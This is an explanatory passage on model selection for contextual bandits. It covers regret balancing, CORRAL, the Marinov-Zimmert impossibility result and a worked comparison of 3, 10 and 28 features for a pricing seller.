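Regret balancing divides the rounds among the learners so that each contributes about the same regret. The original version, in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020), needs an upper bound on the best learner's regret, and the paper proves that nearly optimal regret is impossible without knowing one. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each learner its own regret bound, which may turn out to be false.

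In each round, the master picks the learner whose claimed regret bound is lowest for the number of times it has been used so far. Suppose one learner has a claimed bound of 3√n after n uses and another has 6√n. The master uses the first four times as often, so after 1,000 rounds it has used them 800 and 200 times, and each bound is about 85. If both bounds hold, total regret is at most about 170, compared with about 95 if the master had used only the first learner.

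The master also checks each learner's promise against the rewards the other learners earn. Suppose the first learner has averaged 0.50 over 10,000 rounds, and its promise is to fall short of the best policy by at most 0.03 per round. If the promise holds, the best policy earns at most 0.55 per round, allowing 0.02 for noise. Now suppose the second learner has averaged 0.62 over 2,500 rounds. Allowing 0.04 for noise, the best policy must earn at least 0.58, so the first learner's promise is false and the master drops that learner.

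This test compares earnings, so it can expose a wrong model even when that model fits its own data perfectly. In the example with a straight demand line, the master would drop the seller's line if another learner earned clearly more at prices near 9. This requires some learner on the list to try those prices. The basic version also requires contexts drawn independently from one distribution, since otherwise one learner may have earned more because its rounds were easier.

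If the promises have the form d√n, with a different d for each learner, regret is at most of order (M + d√B)·d√T, where d is the value for the best learner whose promise holds and B is the number of learners whose promises fail. If those B learners all lose a constant amount per round, the master eventually drops them, and the factor in front of d√T falls to M in long runs. Pacchiano and colleagues also apply the method when ε is unknown, giving each learner a different assumed error level. For ten features and a million rounds, eight learners are enough.

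A seller could run copies of PwP with different feature sets in this way, but the method requires regret bounds that hold with high probability, and Xu and Wang's theorem bounds only expected regret.

Later methods do not need a promise about each learner's regret in advance. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) estimates each learner's regret rate during the run. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* takes a similar approach, sampling from a probability distribution over each learner's performance, and proves a regret bound of order dM√T + √(MT), averaged over the prior. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) reports experiments that support the data-driven approach for neural networks that learn by trial and error.

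### Why no method can always match the best class

For a known class of N policies and a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret is of order √(T log N). With a simple choice of learning rate, CORRAL guarantees √T·log N. If T is a million and log N is 1,000, the first bound is about 31,600, while the second is a million, which is as large as T and therefore guarantees nothing.

In their 2020 open problem, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo asked whether any method could do better without knowing the right class. They would have accepted a bound of order T^α(log N)^(1−α) for any fixed α with 1/2 ≤ α < 1, and offered $300 for a solution. Because the exponents add up to 1, such a method would have sublinear regret whenever log N grew more slowly than T.

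Marinov and Zimmert (*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, 2021) proved that no such method exists. In one version of their example, a learner chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.55, and two risky actions. In each round, one risky action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A million advisers each recommend one of the risky actions. Either they are all guessing, or one of them is right 60 per cent of the time. The small class contains only the policy of always taking the safe action, and the large class adds a policy for following each adviser.

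If all the advisers are guessing, each risky round loses 0.05 on average. If one is good, each safe round loses 0.05. The learner sees which advisers were right only in risky rounds, and with a million advisers, some will have good records by luck. It takes about 700 risky rounds for the best lucky record to fall to 60 per cent correct.

The proof depends on the fact that finding out whether a good adviser exists takes about as much data as identifying it. In ModCB's linear setting, by contrast, detecting an improvement takes much less data than learning the coefficients, so a test can be useful there.

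Suppose log N is 100, so a learner that knows it needs the large class can have regret of about 10√T. If a learner guarantees √T when playing safe is best, its regret can be as high as 100√T when an adviser is good. To lower that to 10√T, it has to accept 10√T when playing safe is best too. With independent contexts, Marinov and Zimmert prove this trade-off only for learners that pick a policy before seeing the context, but their negative answer to the open problem covers all learners. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) uses the same construction to rule out a stronger kind of bound for learning with full feedback.

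The extra factor depends on the size of the class, not the number of rounds, so regret for a fixed class can still grow as √T. The factor matters when the feature set has to grow with T. With q = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(qT) is 10,000, while q√T, the kind of bound masters achieve for linear models, is 100,000. Marinov and Zimmert also cite a proof by Zhu and Nowak that no method can always achieve √(qT) for linear models without further assumptions.

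Such assumptions can make the extra regret from choosing features small. *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021) finds that it is negligible under the paper's assumptions, which for nested linear classes include ModCB's requirement that the features be varied enough.

### Choosing between 3, 10 and 28 features

Suppose a seller considers polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 6 in two variables, which have 3, 10 and 28 terms. Suppose also that regret is √(qT) + εT. The table uses the errors from the earlier approximation of 1/u.

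| Features (q) | Model error (ε) | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 55 + 500 = 555 | 1,732 + 500,000 = 501,732 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 100 + 56 = 156 | 3,162 + 56,000 = 59,162 |
| 28 | 0.002 | 167 + 2 = 169 | 5,292 + 2,000 = 7,292 |

Ten features are best for 1,000 rounds, and 28 are best for a million. The switch from ten to 28 comes at about 1,550 rounds. Three features are best only for the first ten rounds.

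The choice of features also depends on how model error affects regret. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that adding features never increases a linear model's error. But if the error term in the table were ε√q·T, as it can be in linear bandits, 28 features would be best at both horizons.

A seller who doesn't know ε could compare the earnings from each feature set. In the long run, using 28 features earns 0.054 more per round than using ten. If revenue per round has a standard deviation of 0.5, this difference reaches two standard errors only after nearly 700 rounds with each set, or about 1,400 in total, which is too many for a seller with 1,000 rounds.

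If we ignore constants and logarithms, CORRAL's regret formula for three learners gives about 520 for 1,000 rounds and 23,600 for a million. The regret over 1,000 rounds is worse than that of committing to either 10 or 28 features, but over a million rounds it is less than half that of committing to 10. However, the constants are large, and with the learning rate the theorem prescribes, the guarantee would exceed T, the number of rounds, in both cases.

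If the seller must commit in advance, 28 features are the safer choice here. Choosing 28 when ten would have been best adds 13 to the regret over 1,000 rounds, while choosing ten when 28 would have been best adds almost 52,000 over a million rounds.
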